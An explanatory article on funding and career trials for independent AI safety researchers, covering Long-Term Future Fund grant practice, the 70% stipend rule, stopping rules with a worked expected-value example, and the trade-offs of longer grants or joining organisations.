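# Trial periods and stopping rules for independent AI safety research

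## How grants for independent research work, and what a trial period is

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many researchers work at AI companies, universities, government institutes or nonprofits. Independent researchers do the same kind of work on personal grants or savings, without an employer or university directing it. Some are recent graduates trying to enter the field, others have left careers in software or physics, and a few have lived on grants for years.

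Much of this work is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It often needs little more than a computer, some rented processing power and time to think, so a few tens of thousands of dollars can pay for several months of it. Funders and experienced researchers often advise newcomers to treat a first grant as a trial period, a fixed stretch of research, usually two to six months, meant to show whether the person should continue. The trial tests fit, which means how well someone can do a kind of work, and keep doing it, compared with their other options.

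### Living on a grant

An applicant proposes some work, a length of time and a budget. If the funder agrees, it sends the money and the applicant decides how to spend each day. A grantee has a fixed end date, no promise of more money and often no supervisor. To get a renewal, which is a further grant from the same funder, they have to make their case again. An employee, by contrast, has a manager and usually a contract with no end date, and a PhD student has a supervisor, several years to work in and a degree at the end.

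BlueDot, a UK organisation that runs AI safety courses, offers *Career Transition Grants* to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. Under the grant terms, the money is neither a salary nor payment for services, and the agreement rules out any employment relationship. In practice the grantee is a kind of freelancer. The former grantee who wrote *I'm leaving AI alignment* settled on $5,000 a month, which may seem high to a student but low to a software developer. That sum also had to cover social insurance, time spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without income.

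### The Long-Term Future Fund

From 2017 until 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of the main sources of these grants. It was part of EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The LTFF made mostly small grants to people and projects working on catastrophic risks, above all from AI. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, counts more than 820 grants over the fund's life, worth just under $35 million in total.

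Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's growth came between 2020 and early 2023. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), written when Bergal stepped down as chair, reports that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. The number of grants rose almost eightfold, while the average grant changed little, from about $38,000 to about $35,000.

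The staff did not grow to match. Fund managers generally worked on the LTFF three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. Half of applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 heard back within 29 days, but the mean wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days. Managers working so few hours could not follow each grantee's research from week to week.

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) describes how the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided on grants. One fund manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average cleared a threshold, which depended on how much money was available.

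The LTFF's public payout reports list its grants and, for some of them, the fund managers' reasons. The report for May 2023 to March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues) includes $40,000 to Logan Smith for six months of work on language-model tools for alignment research, and $82,298 to Samuel Brown for twelve months of alignment research. The previous report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes a year-long stipend of $220,000 for Alexander Turner, who had already received three LTFF grants of about $30,000 each between 2020 and 2022.

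Zhang and Parikh also wrote fictional but representative examples of grants, combining details from real applications, to show donors what more money would fund. One gives a physics PhD student $7,500 for a four-month move into AI safety. Another gives a machine-learning graduate $75,000 for nine months of work with a senior researcher. A third gives a former research manager $32,000 for four months to recover from a strain injury and explore a career in independent research.

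Another invented applicant had already held a grant to learn about machine-learning safety, had produced no substantial results, and wanted $85,000 to spend a year in a more theoretical area. Zhang and Parikh placed that request in a tier that would be funded only if the fund raised about $7.5 million in six months, and its target was $5 million. Most of the personal stipends in these real and invented examples last between four months and a year.

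### The six-month grant at 70% of industry pay

The LTFF's clearest statement about trial grants is a forum comment that Thomas Larsen, then a guest (temporary) fund manager, wrote around spring 2023. His impression was that the LTFF was often "pretty excited" about giving people grants of around six months to try alignment research. The grants would pay 70% of what the person could earn in industry, and the fund could continue its support if they seemed to be doing well.

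Larsen said that pay sometimes rose to the market rate after a good first grant, but that 70% was the norm. The fund considered the quality of the research, the salary the person was giving up, and how much they needed the money, including where they lived and whether they had a family. A person who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70% of that, while someone who could earn $50,000 might reasonably get all of it or more.

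Larsen said the discount was there "basically to prevent grift". Oliver Habryka, a permanent fund manager, explains it more fully in the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, where the same rule appears as "industry stipend minus 30%". He says the rule let applicants work out a reasonable request without much back and forth. The level was also a compromise between paying so little that talented people would go into industry and paying so much that the fund would attract people who expected light supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress.

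For an engineer on $150,000 a year, the rule gives $52,500 for six months. But Habryka also thought that self-employed people should generally receive 20% to 40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If the fund added that on top of the 70%, the stipend would be 84% to 98% of the industry salary. If it did not, the real pay cut was much larger than 30%.

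The rule was a starting point for negotiation, and Habryka was reconsidering it in 2023. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the field, had collapsed in November 2022, and many projects could no longer pay what they used to. By late 2024, the fund estimated in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years of work, or about $100,000 each.

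### The parts of a trial

Larsen's six-month grant had a time limit, and the funder made a decision at the end. A full trial period also gives researchers a way to decide for themselves. It starts with a question that a few months of work can answer, and it has an end date, checkpoints and criteria for judging progress.

Suppose a software engineer has six months of funding to try interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. That is enough time to find out whether they can produce an interpretability result that working researchers want to build on, but whether they would be good at AI safety is too broad a question to settle.

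The engineer then sets checkpoints, which are dates for comparing progress with stated criteria. By the end of the second month, they should have reproduced a published result. By the end of the fourth, they should have written up a result of their own and shown it to several people in the field. Before they begin, they also write down a stopping rule, a condition under which they will stop or change course. For example, they might decide to spend the last two months applying for jobs if none of those readers thinks the result is worth extending.

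A trial can end in three ways:

- *Continue.* The researcher applies for a renewal, or for money from another funder.
- *Change direction.* They move to another research topic, or to a different role such as engineering or policy.
- *Look for a job.* This could be at an AI safety organisation or back in their old profession.

At the LTFF's average response time, a grantee who wanted a renewal without a gap in pay had to apply about two months before the money ran out. In a six-month trial, that is the end of month four, when the grantee may have only one finished piece of work to show.

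Among current programmes, BlueDot's career transition grants come closest to this design. Applicants set out the outputs, tests and decision points they expect. During the grant, they send weekly updates and meet a contact at BlueDot to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. They write a short report at the end, and anyone who finds a full-time role before then returns the unspent money. Earlier in 2026, BlueDot also asked applicants what they were most uncertain about and how they would use the grant to find out, and told them not to plan on "six months alone with a laptop". BlueDot doesn't ask for a stopping rule, so the decision to quit still depends on judgement at the time.

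### Tests of fit, upskilling grants and project grants

A six-month stipend may be an upskilling grant rather than a trial. An upskilling grant pays for study and practice and does not require research results. *Career development and transition funding*, from Coefficient Giving (a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), includes several examples. In one, a software engineer studies for three months to gain certificates in information security. The grant has worked if the engineer passes, whether or not they turn out to be good at the job.

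A project grant pays for a defined piece of work, and the funder can judge it by whether that work appears. Zhang and colleagues report that the LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 for computing time to build a benchmark, a standard test of AI models. They also describe a $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn research that was already largely finished and posted online into an academic publication. The quality of that research was no longer in doubt, so the funder could learn little about fit from the grant.

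Many grants mix these purposes. In another of Coefficient Giving's examples, a physics PhD spends six months on a self-guided machine-learning course and on interpretability projects. The course is upskilling, while the projects could test fit if the physicist decides beforehand what a poor result would look like. Otherwise, the six months can go well and still leave the physicist unsure whether to do research for a living.

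### What is available in 2026

The LTFF no longer takes new applicants, so the payout reports of 2019 to 2024 and the 70% rule describe how the fund used to work. Its head, Caleb Parikh, announced on 11 August 2026 that it was closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (calebp, 2026), he explained that other funders now run large programmes in the same area, including career transition grants, and that the fund managers had other work they wanted to do. Some of the grants he liked best, such as unusual grants to individuals, had also created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind EA Funds. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor fund.

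The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from individuals at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes grants by size, not length. Someone can still ask for six months of research money, but Lundin, who runs the fund, is most concerned about a shortage of new organisations. He thinks the field already has plenty of ways to find and develop people. Individuals can also apply to *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026 to coordinate several donors. The plan was to give away about $20 million in the first round and hold further rounds roughly every three months.

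BlueDot and Coefficient Giving are more natural places to ask for a trial. BlueDot has made 84 career transition grants worth $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each. It also offers quick grants of up to $20,000, which can cover living costs, but based on the totals in BlueDot's *Grants*, these average only about $3,200, too little for most people to live on for several months.

Fellowships have a fixed term and are less solitary. At Pivotal, a London programme, fellows spend nine weeks on a research project with a mentor and can then apply for an extension. Harvard career services reported in a notice for the early 2026 programme that 70% of extension applicants from the latest cohort got funding for up to six more months. That figure leaves out fellows who never applied, so the share of the whole cohort that carried on was probably lower. OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship* is a pilot that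 gives outside researchers a stipend and mentoring.

The AI company Thinking Machines offers narrower grants, which consist of credits for Tinker, its service for training models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). The credits can pay for experiments but not living expenses, so a researcher would need a stipend from somewhere else. The application rules provide for check-ins on a schedule that suits the project (*Safety Research Grants*).

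| Programme | Support | Length | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot career transition grants | $20,000 to $200,000, full-time only | Agreed case by case | Open |
| Coefficient Giving career funding | Study, exploration or a career move | Three to six months in many of its examples | Open |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | Set by the proposal | Open |
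| Pivotal fellowship, as described by Harvard career services | £6,000 to £8,000, plus a mentor | Nine weeks, then up to six months | Early 2026 programme finished |
| OpenAI *Safety Fellowship* | Monthly stipend, computing and mentoring | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Under way |
| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Up to six months | Applications closed on 25 September |

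## The case for a short trial with a stopping rule

### Why a funder would pay for one

Adam Gleave, one of the LTFF's managers, explained in the public forum Q&A *Long-Term Future Fund: Ask Us Anything!* (December 2020) why he thought it worth paying people to work alone for a while. He thought most employers were right to avoid risky hires, because firing people tends to damage morale, and internships and probation periods take up a lot of a supervisor's time. As a result, people who might turn out to be excellent, but might also turn out badly, often get no offer. A grant lets such a person spend some months building a portfolio, which makes hiring them less risky for an employer who likes the work.

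Linda Linsefors, a questioner in the session, argued that entry-level AI safety jobs were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence about how well someone would have done. Gleave largely agreed. He often saw AI PhD programmes reject extremely talented people who he was sure would have had an offer a few years earlier. He also thought most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while mentoring new staff properly. He was happy for the fund to act as a "bridge" for people likely to meet the hiring bar within a few years, though he preferred organisations for the long run.

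The LTFF set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants. It practised hits-based giving, which means backing many projects that will probably fail for the sake of a few large successes. A long shot could therefore get a first grant, but a renewal required strong progress, and the managers had to believe that independent work was still the person's best option. Gleave expected most grants to end without a renewal, partly because many were for career changes or one-off projects. In the latest round, the fund renewed its support for Robert Miles and Joe Collman, whom it first funded in April and November 2019. A funder that takes long shots needs a higher bar for renewals, since otherwise it would keep funding projects that had failed.

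Some of those bets also hurt the grantee. In June 2021, a commenter on *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (Jonas_, 2021) described the LTFF's managers as sceptical of independent researchers. Oliver Habryka replied that he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many of them, and expected great things to come out of independent research. But he thought it was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, who would waste their abilities and perhaps have a bad time. A funder who could recognise those people from their applications would turn them down, so a trial is for cases where neither the funder nor the applicant can tell whether independent research will suit the applicant.

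The commenter objected that applicants know their own situation better than busy grantmakers do, and that graduate school can trap people too, for five to ten times as long. A fund manager answered that the risk does not grow in proportion to the time, because many people quit a PhD that doesn't suit them. The commenter then suggested telling grantees that they could quit whenever they liked and return the unspent money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times but was not confident. In principle, such an offer makes a long grant as easy to leave as a short one, but the grantee still has to decide when to quit and may keep putting it off.

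### Alexander Turner's grants

The LTFF's grants to Alexander Turner show what funding in stages can look like. It gave him $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI designs would seek power, and another $30,000 in 2021 to work on how AI systems can avoid side effects. In 2022 it added $31,500 to his stipend for a research fellowship at CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley. After these three grants, which totalled $91,500, it approved a $220,000 stipend in 2023. That year it also made a separate grant of $115,411 to a five-person team that Turner led.

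Habryka's assessment of Turner's grants, in the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, is a good argument for judging people by their work. He disagreed quite strongly with most of the research directions Turner had chosen, but he counted the grants among the best the LTFF had made in recent years because Turner did high-quality work and got more insight out of those directions than Habryka had expected. Habryka could not have learned this from a proposal alone, because it would have described a direction he already doubted.

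Turner's case is a success selected in hindsight, and the fund did not design the sequence of grants as a trial. The second grant was no larger than the first, and there is no public record of a stopping rule. The fund had not yet paid out the $220,000 when the report appeared. Still, if the work in 2020 had been poor, the fund could have stopped after $30,000.

### A worked example

The advantage of a trial depends on how well it separates people who should continue from those who should stop. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much.

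Suppose a person has a 0.3 chance of being a good fit for independent research. Each month of research is worth +3 if they are a good fit and −1 if they are not, compared with the job they would give up. Before anyone knows whether they are a good fit, a month is worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 on average. The person can commit to 24 months, or try research for four months and do the other 20 only if they pass.

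| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to 24 months | 24 × 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Four-month trial that sorts people perfectly | 0.8 + 0.3 × 60 | 18.8 |
| Trial that passes 80% of good fits and 30% of poor fits | 0.8 + 14.4 − 4.2 | 11.0 |
| Trial that passes 40% of good fits and 30% of poor fits | 0.8 + 7.2 − 4.2 | 3.8 |

The 0.8 is the value of the four trial months, which everyone works. After that, continuing gains a good fit 60 (20 months at +3) and loses a poor fit 20. The perfect trial is worth almost four times as much as the commitment because it keeps all those gains and avoids all those losses.

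A trial that makes mistakes can still be worth having. If it passes a share *g* of good fits and a share *b* of poor fits, its value is 0.8 + 18*g* − 14*b*. With *b* at 30%, the trial is worth more than the commitment as long as *g* is above about 46%. Below that, it turns away so many good fits that committing without a trial would be better. The last trial in the table passes 40% of good fits and 30% of poor fits, which is barely better than drawing lots.

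The value of a trial also depends on the starting chance of a good fit. If that chance is 0.2, committing to 24 months has an expected value of −4.8, while the 80%/30% trial is worth +4.0. These figures illustrate Gleave's argument that a trial makes it reasonable for someone with a low chance of a good fit to start. At a chance of 0.6, the commitment is worth 33.6 and the trial 32.0. The two plans have equal expected value at a chance of about 0.54, so someone who already has strong evidence of fit gains little from another test.

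The calculation assumes that a person who commits to 24 months never leaves early. If they noticed after four months that things were going badly and quit, the long commitment would be worth as much as the trial. The case for a short trial therefore depends on people being slow to quit when they have no set date for deciding.

### Why the rule should come first

People might be slow to quit something that is failing partly because they chose it themselves, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment. In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two product areas would get $10 million for development, while others read that someone else had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, which made the choice look either good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the two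 areas. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that area about $13 million on average. The averages in the other three groups were between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing it. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, found little evidence of it in seven comparisons of marketing decisions, with 365 subjects. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers. Participants put more money into whichever product was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022 on its *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support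 for Staw.

Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left that step out, which may matter for grantees. A grantee has written a whole application arguing that the project is a good idea, so they are more like Staw's students. But students spending imaginary money are in a very different position from someone deciding about their own career, so these experiments are weak evidence either way.

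For *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people who could not make up their minds tossed a virtual coin, more than 20,000 times in all. People whose toss came up for a change were about 25% more likely to report making one than people whose toss came up against it. On important questions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, they were also happier six months later. Since the tosses were random, the result suggests that people who are torn tend to wait too long.

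Levitt's result is limited because his volunteers had chosen to let a coin help them decide, they reported their own happiness, and many did not answer the later surveys. Quitting a job was one of the changes he studied, so the result supports starting a research trial as much as ending one. It is most useful for breaking ties: if a researcher reaches a checkpoint and the evidence is evenly balanced, they should probably change something.

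Even if Staw was wrong, writing the rule beforehand has a more practical benefit. Research results are usually ambiguous, and after four months almost any result can look promising to the person who produced it. A researcher who wrote down at the start what would count as a poor result has less room to reinterpret one.

They also can't count on the funder to do this for them. Habryka said in the Long-Term Future Fund session that the fund had not historically made forecasts about its grants. When he made forecasts for LessWrong, the forum he runs, a useful set took him at least five to ten hours, and it was hard to get five fund managers to agree on the wording. Another manager said they had sometimes noted what would convince them a grant was a good idea, but had no formal process. This is much easier for a researcher, who has only one project and no committee to persuade.

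### What to put in the rule

A usable stopping rule first specifies what evidence will count, which should be something another person can inspect, such as working code, a reproduced result or a written finding. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025) gives two reasons not to count effort or enthusiasm as evidence. Academic types often spend months reading papers before they write any code, and novices tend to become convinced of a research direction well before they can recognise a bad one. He adds that research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, develops slowly. Four months can show how well someone carries out experiments and how fast they learn, but a weak choice of topic at that stage is no reason to stop.

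The researcher next needs a threshold and someone to judge whether the work meets it. In the LTFF session, one contributor suggested forecasting whether a named outsider would, 12 months later, rate their excitement about a grant at seven or more out of ten. The outsider should be someone the managers trusted and who would probably hear about the project anyway, so that asking would take little effort. Similarly, researchers can ask one or two people in the field, before starting, to score a draft on a set date. Friends may be too kind, so it helps to ask for a judgment that has consequences, such as whether they would recommend the author for a job. The judges should also score the quality of the work separately from the topic, as Habryka did with Turner.

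With numbers like those in the worked example, a rule that ends the trial at the first disappointing result would do more harm than good. Failing another 10% of good fits loses 1.8, more than the 1.4 saved by failing another 10% of poor fits. It makes more sense to allow one change of direction and stop if the next result is also poor.

Nanda's guide can help set the timing of checkpoints. He gives newcomers at most one month to learn the basics, then two to four weeks for throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks and move on to longer projects if things go well. Within a project, he recommends trying another approach after two hours without learning anything, and says they can pick another problem after two or three dead ends. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes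 a similar routine for an established team, which checks after about two weeks whether its exploration has found something true and useful.

Those limits are for projects, so a dead end after two weeks is no reason to leave the field. But they show how little research fits into a short trial. A beginner who followed Nanda's timetable could spend up to two months on basics and small exercises, leaving only half of a four-month trial for a serious project. It would be better to learn the basics before the trial, in evenings or on an upskilling grant. Even a weekend project can help, and Nanda thinks it teaches people more about whether they want to do this research than a lot of reading would.

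Finally, the stopping rule needs dates for applying for jobs or more money. LTFF applicants waited a mean of 54 days for a decision, and in 2021 the money typically took another three and a half weeks to arrive. Together that is about 11 weeks, well over half of a four-month trial. Fixed application rounds can make the wait longer, because anyone who just misses a deadline has to wait for the next one. The LTFF switched to rounds in early 2025, as *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025) announced. A researcher should ask their funder how long decisions and payments take now.

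### A sample four-month plan

Suppose a data scientist wants to try evaluations research, which tests what AI models can do and how they behave. They already know the basics and have money for 16 weeks. They want to find out whether they can produce a result that people who build evaluations would use. The scores and dates below are again invented.

| Time | Work | Evidence at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
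| Before week 1 | Write the rule and find two experienced researchers to act as judges | Both judges accept the dates and the scoring question |
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Reproduce a published evaluation and try three projects of up to five days each | A reproduction within five percentage points of the published score, and a two-page report on one small project |
| Weeks 5 to 8 | Main project, in two-week sprints | A draft that both judges score out of ten in week 8 |
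| Weeks 9 to 16 | Depends on the scores | A final report |

If the researcher has neither the reproduction nor the report after week 4, they stop and look for a job. If they have one of the two, they continue with a simpler main project. In week 8, each judge says how strongly they would support giving the researcher six more months of funding.

- *Both scores are seven or more.* The data scientist applies for a renewal in week 9 and continues the project.
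- *Only one score is seven or more.* They change one thing, such as the topic or working alone, and start applying for jobs in week 9. The judges score the new work in week 12. If both scores are now at least seven, they apply for a renewal. Otherwise they spend the last four weeks on the job search.
- *Neither score reaches seven.* They write up what they have in week 9 and spend the rest of the time looking for a job.

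Even the best of these results leaves a gap in funding. If the data scientist applies at the start of week 9 and the funder takes 11 weeks, the new money arrives at the end of week 19, three weeks after the old money runs out. They need at least a month's living costs in reserve, from savings or the original budget. A rejection would come around the end of week 16, just as their income stopped, so they should send out some job applications in week 9 even if both judges liked the work.

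## The case for longer grants, and the case for joining an organisation

The data scientist in that plan has to start looking for money or a job halfway through the trial, even if the work is going well. Supporters of longer grants think the harm from this kind of insecurity outweighs what a trial saves. Others think the data scientist would do better in an organisation, with a salary and a supervisor.

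### Why three months may be too short

In August 2023, when the LTFF was short of money, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) asked donors for about $2.7 million for the fund over six months. In the comments, Caleb Parikh (calebp) guessed that $100 was as useful to the fund then as $140 would be three months later, because it had unusually many good applications and expected large donations towards the end of the year. A donor, TylerMaule, asked why the fund didn't pay half of each stipend now and hold another round in three months.

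One of the LTFF's managers argued that doing independent research on a 12-month grant was already hard enough, and that with three-month grants the fund would lose some people to universities and companies. Most grantees had good alternatives, often much better paid, so the manager expected many to spend a large part of each grant looking for jobs. Three-month grants would also be awkward for people with commitments to others. A project leader would struggle to hire anyone, and the manager doubted that the fund could pay for part of a graduate student's semester.

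Slow decisions would have made this worse. With the LTFF's usual wait of about 11 weeks from application to payment, someone with 13 weeks of funding would have had to apply for more at the end of week two.

The donor accepted that staged payments had drawbacks but still preferred to fund 14 researchers in stages rather than 10 of similar quality upfront. The manager answered that the fund couldn't plan around money nobody had promised, and invited large donors to make firm commitments.

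Fourteen researchers produce more than ten if insecurity reduces each one's output by less than about 29%. Spending one working day a week on job applications reduces output by 20%, which favours the donor's plan, but spending two days reduces it by 40%, which favours the manager's. The donor, however, wanted to stretch the fund's money through a shortage. A test of fit is narrower, because a funder can give a newcomer one short trial without putting everyone else on three-month grants.

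### Grants of two to five years

The opposite proposal is to fund people with a good record for two to five years at a time. Grantees would write fewer applications and could plan further ahead, and funders would have fewer applications to read. Supporters think the main benefit is job security, which people tend to value more as they get older or have children. Some researchers have reapplied every year without being refused, so for them the yearly application takes up time and almost never changes the decision. They would probably also return money they didn't need.

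Grantmakers may underrate the insecurity of short grants because they usually have permanent jobs themselves. One former grantee said insecurity was a huge reason for leaving grant-funded work. A funder that offers only short grants also never hears from people who can't take the risk, such as some parents and people with large mortgages. Insecurity also has a direct financial cost, because grantees have to save for gaps between grants.

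The main objection to long grants is that they tie up money. A funder that gives a senior researcher $300,000 for three years can't use that money in years two and three for a newcomer who might be better. Many funders don't have several years of money in the bank, and their donors complain if they seem to be holding on to funds. The Centre for Effective Altruism briefly offered two-year renewals to people building local groups, then stopped because its own funding was uncertain.

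Some opponents also argue that workplaces with secure jobs, such as governments and big technology companies, get less done per person. That argument is weak without figures, because those workplaces differ from less secure ones in many ways besides job security.

A grant that continues by default might meet both concerns. In the United States, most companies can dismiss employees at short notice, so on paper an employee has less security than someone with a one-year contract. But employees usually expect to stay and don't have to reapply. A grant could work the same way, with monthly payments and regular updates until either side gives notice. The funder would need someone to follow the work closely, which the LTFF's part-time managers couldn't do.

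The LTFF sometimes committed for longer. Bergal and colleagues describe a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy for research on the mathematical theory of learning and its application to alignment. The grant covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, paid the other half. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged relatively little with the central theory and found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. He would have learned little about such work from a four-month checkpoint. But unlike most newcomers, Kosoy had a second funder and had already held a similar LTFF grant in 2020.

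For newcomers, the best argument for a longer grant is that skills take time to build. Someone may need a year of study before they can do a specialised project well, and another year to do it. A funder that pays only for the project assumes that people can leave their old work for a year and then go back. After two years away, they may have lost most of their chances in their previous career.

This is a good reason not to judge a beginner by four months of results in a subject that takes years to learn. But if two years away can end someone's old career, a person who turns out to be a poor fit loses far more on a two-year grant than on a short one. A better plan is to start with an upskilling grant, check how fast the person is learning, and follow it with a research trial if that goes well.

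### Refusals when money is short

It is risky to treat a refused renewal as the result of a trial, because the decision depends partly on how much money the funder has. The LTFF raised its bar at the end of 2022, when the whole field had less money. According to Bergal and colleagues, 28% of the LTFF's grants from earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. In 2023 it also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above the bar.

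Out of 100 typical grants from early 2022, 72 would have passed the higher bar, and the fund would have paid only about 43 without delay. The other 57 or so applicants would have been refused or had to wait, for work that the fund had recently been willing to support.

The bar then rose several more times. Zhang and colleagues report that it peaked in about September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early-2023 level by the time they wrote in 2024. An application that narrowly failed at the peak could have succeeded a few months later. The fund also became stricter about mechanistic interpretability research because more funders and employers supported it. Someone in that area could lose a renewal even if their work was as good as before.

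Refused applicants usually couldn't find out which of these reasons applied, because the fund generally gave them no feedback. A refusal may still force someone to stop for lack of money. But they should ask people who know the research whether it was good enough to continue, and ask the funder whether it would have renewed the grant in a normal year.

Grant refusals may become better evidence if money becomes less scarce. calebp wrote in August 2026 that funders were looking for ways to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Delays would still cause trouble. Lundin warns that people who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD or a secure job.

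### The case for an organisation

Adam Gleave's main doubt about independent research would apply to a grant of any length. In the 2020 Long-Term Future Fund session, he said it was hard for people to do great work independently and that organisations had "huge advantages" in structure and mentorship. He wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. He also thought working alone was much worse for people who might want a traditional career later. If organisations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster.

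Asya Bergal, another fund manager, agreed with Linda Linsefors that there weren't enough jobs, and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Linsefors also pointed out that the founders of existing AI safety organisations had not had AI safety mentors. Independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did, and she thought loose groups built on personal connections could grow more flexibly than formal employers. The founders show that people can do good work without a mentor, but looking only at them overlooks everyone who tried the same thing and gave up.

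Employers can also restrict research. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for anything unflattering. Researchers then hesitated to start projects they might not be able to publish. Some LTFF managers worried about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities, so they were more willing than Gleave to fund independent work.

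Still, the fund's managers saw personal advantages in joining an institution. Zhang and colleagues describe a grant of $40,680 to Gabriel Mukobi for a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. The managers compared him with graduates of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. They thought a master's student faced lower risks and fewer personal downsides than an independent researcher, because universities tend to provide more social support and better safeguards for mental health. The degree would also help if he wanted to do a PhD or work in policy, though he might get less mentoring in alignment.

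Mukobi published several papers, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and graduated early enough that he didn't need the full grant. But the managers had judged him better than the median MATS graduate at motivating himself and finding research directions. He might have done well alone too, so his success is little evidence about which route is better for other people.

In their appeal for donations, Linch and calebp listed reasons not to give, including the risk that small grants support a community of grant-seekers who would be more useful in technology, policy or academic jobs.

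Some researchers have tried to get some of the benefits of having an employer while staying independent. In the 2020 session, a board member of IGDORE, a virtual research institute, said that such institutes could manage academic grants for their members and act as formal employers, which can help with health cover and welfare benefits. This arrangement covers some of the administration but doesn't provide the mentor Gleave had in mind.

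### Competition for places

Joining an organisation is only an option for people who can get in. MATS places about 120 fellows in each round, and MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
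| Got an invitation to a test or interview, or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. A third of the people that mentors ranked therefore had no immediate offer.

Transformer reported that applications to MATS had grown about 20-fold in three years and that its admission rate was close to Harvard's. The growth has been uneven. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for the sixth round, 878 for the seventh and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. The programme is moving to three rounds a year, which will create more places but may also attract more applicants.

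In October 2025, a former technical researcher who had become co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub advised others to consider contributing by managing researchers, running programmes, grantmaking or communications. The former researcher argued that far fewer people apply for these jobs and that applicants who understand research are hard to find, but gave no figures. Some readers suspected that the competition was just as strong, since people without a technical background can apply too.

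The adviser's own move was a kind of trial. They had planned to return to research after a year, but found they enjoyed running an organisation more. After a disappointing research trial, someone could test another role in the same way, with a salary and colleagues.

### Where the positions part

The three positions differ on whether fit shows within months. Fit is more likely to show that quickly in experimental work, where a project can take days or weeks, than in theory like Kosoy's. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* provides some evidence for trials. It compared applications with mentors' later ratings of fellows in three rounds of 55 to 67 fellows each, and the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Mentors evidently based their ratings on much that the applications had not shown. But the data cover only people who got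 in, which makes applications look less informative than they are, and a mentor's rating after one project may be a poor guide to a whole career.

They also disagree about whether the harm from insecurity outweighs the benefit of early exit. In the worked example, the trial that passed 80% of good fits would lose its advantage if about 43% of those people then left because of insecurity. That rate would be very high, but it leaves out people who never apply because they need a steady income. The balance also changes over a career. A newcomer's fit is very uncertain, so an early exit can save a lot, but asking a proven researcher to reapply every year causes the same worry and provides much less information.

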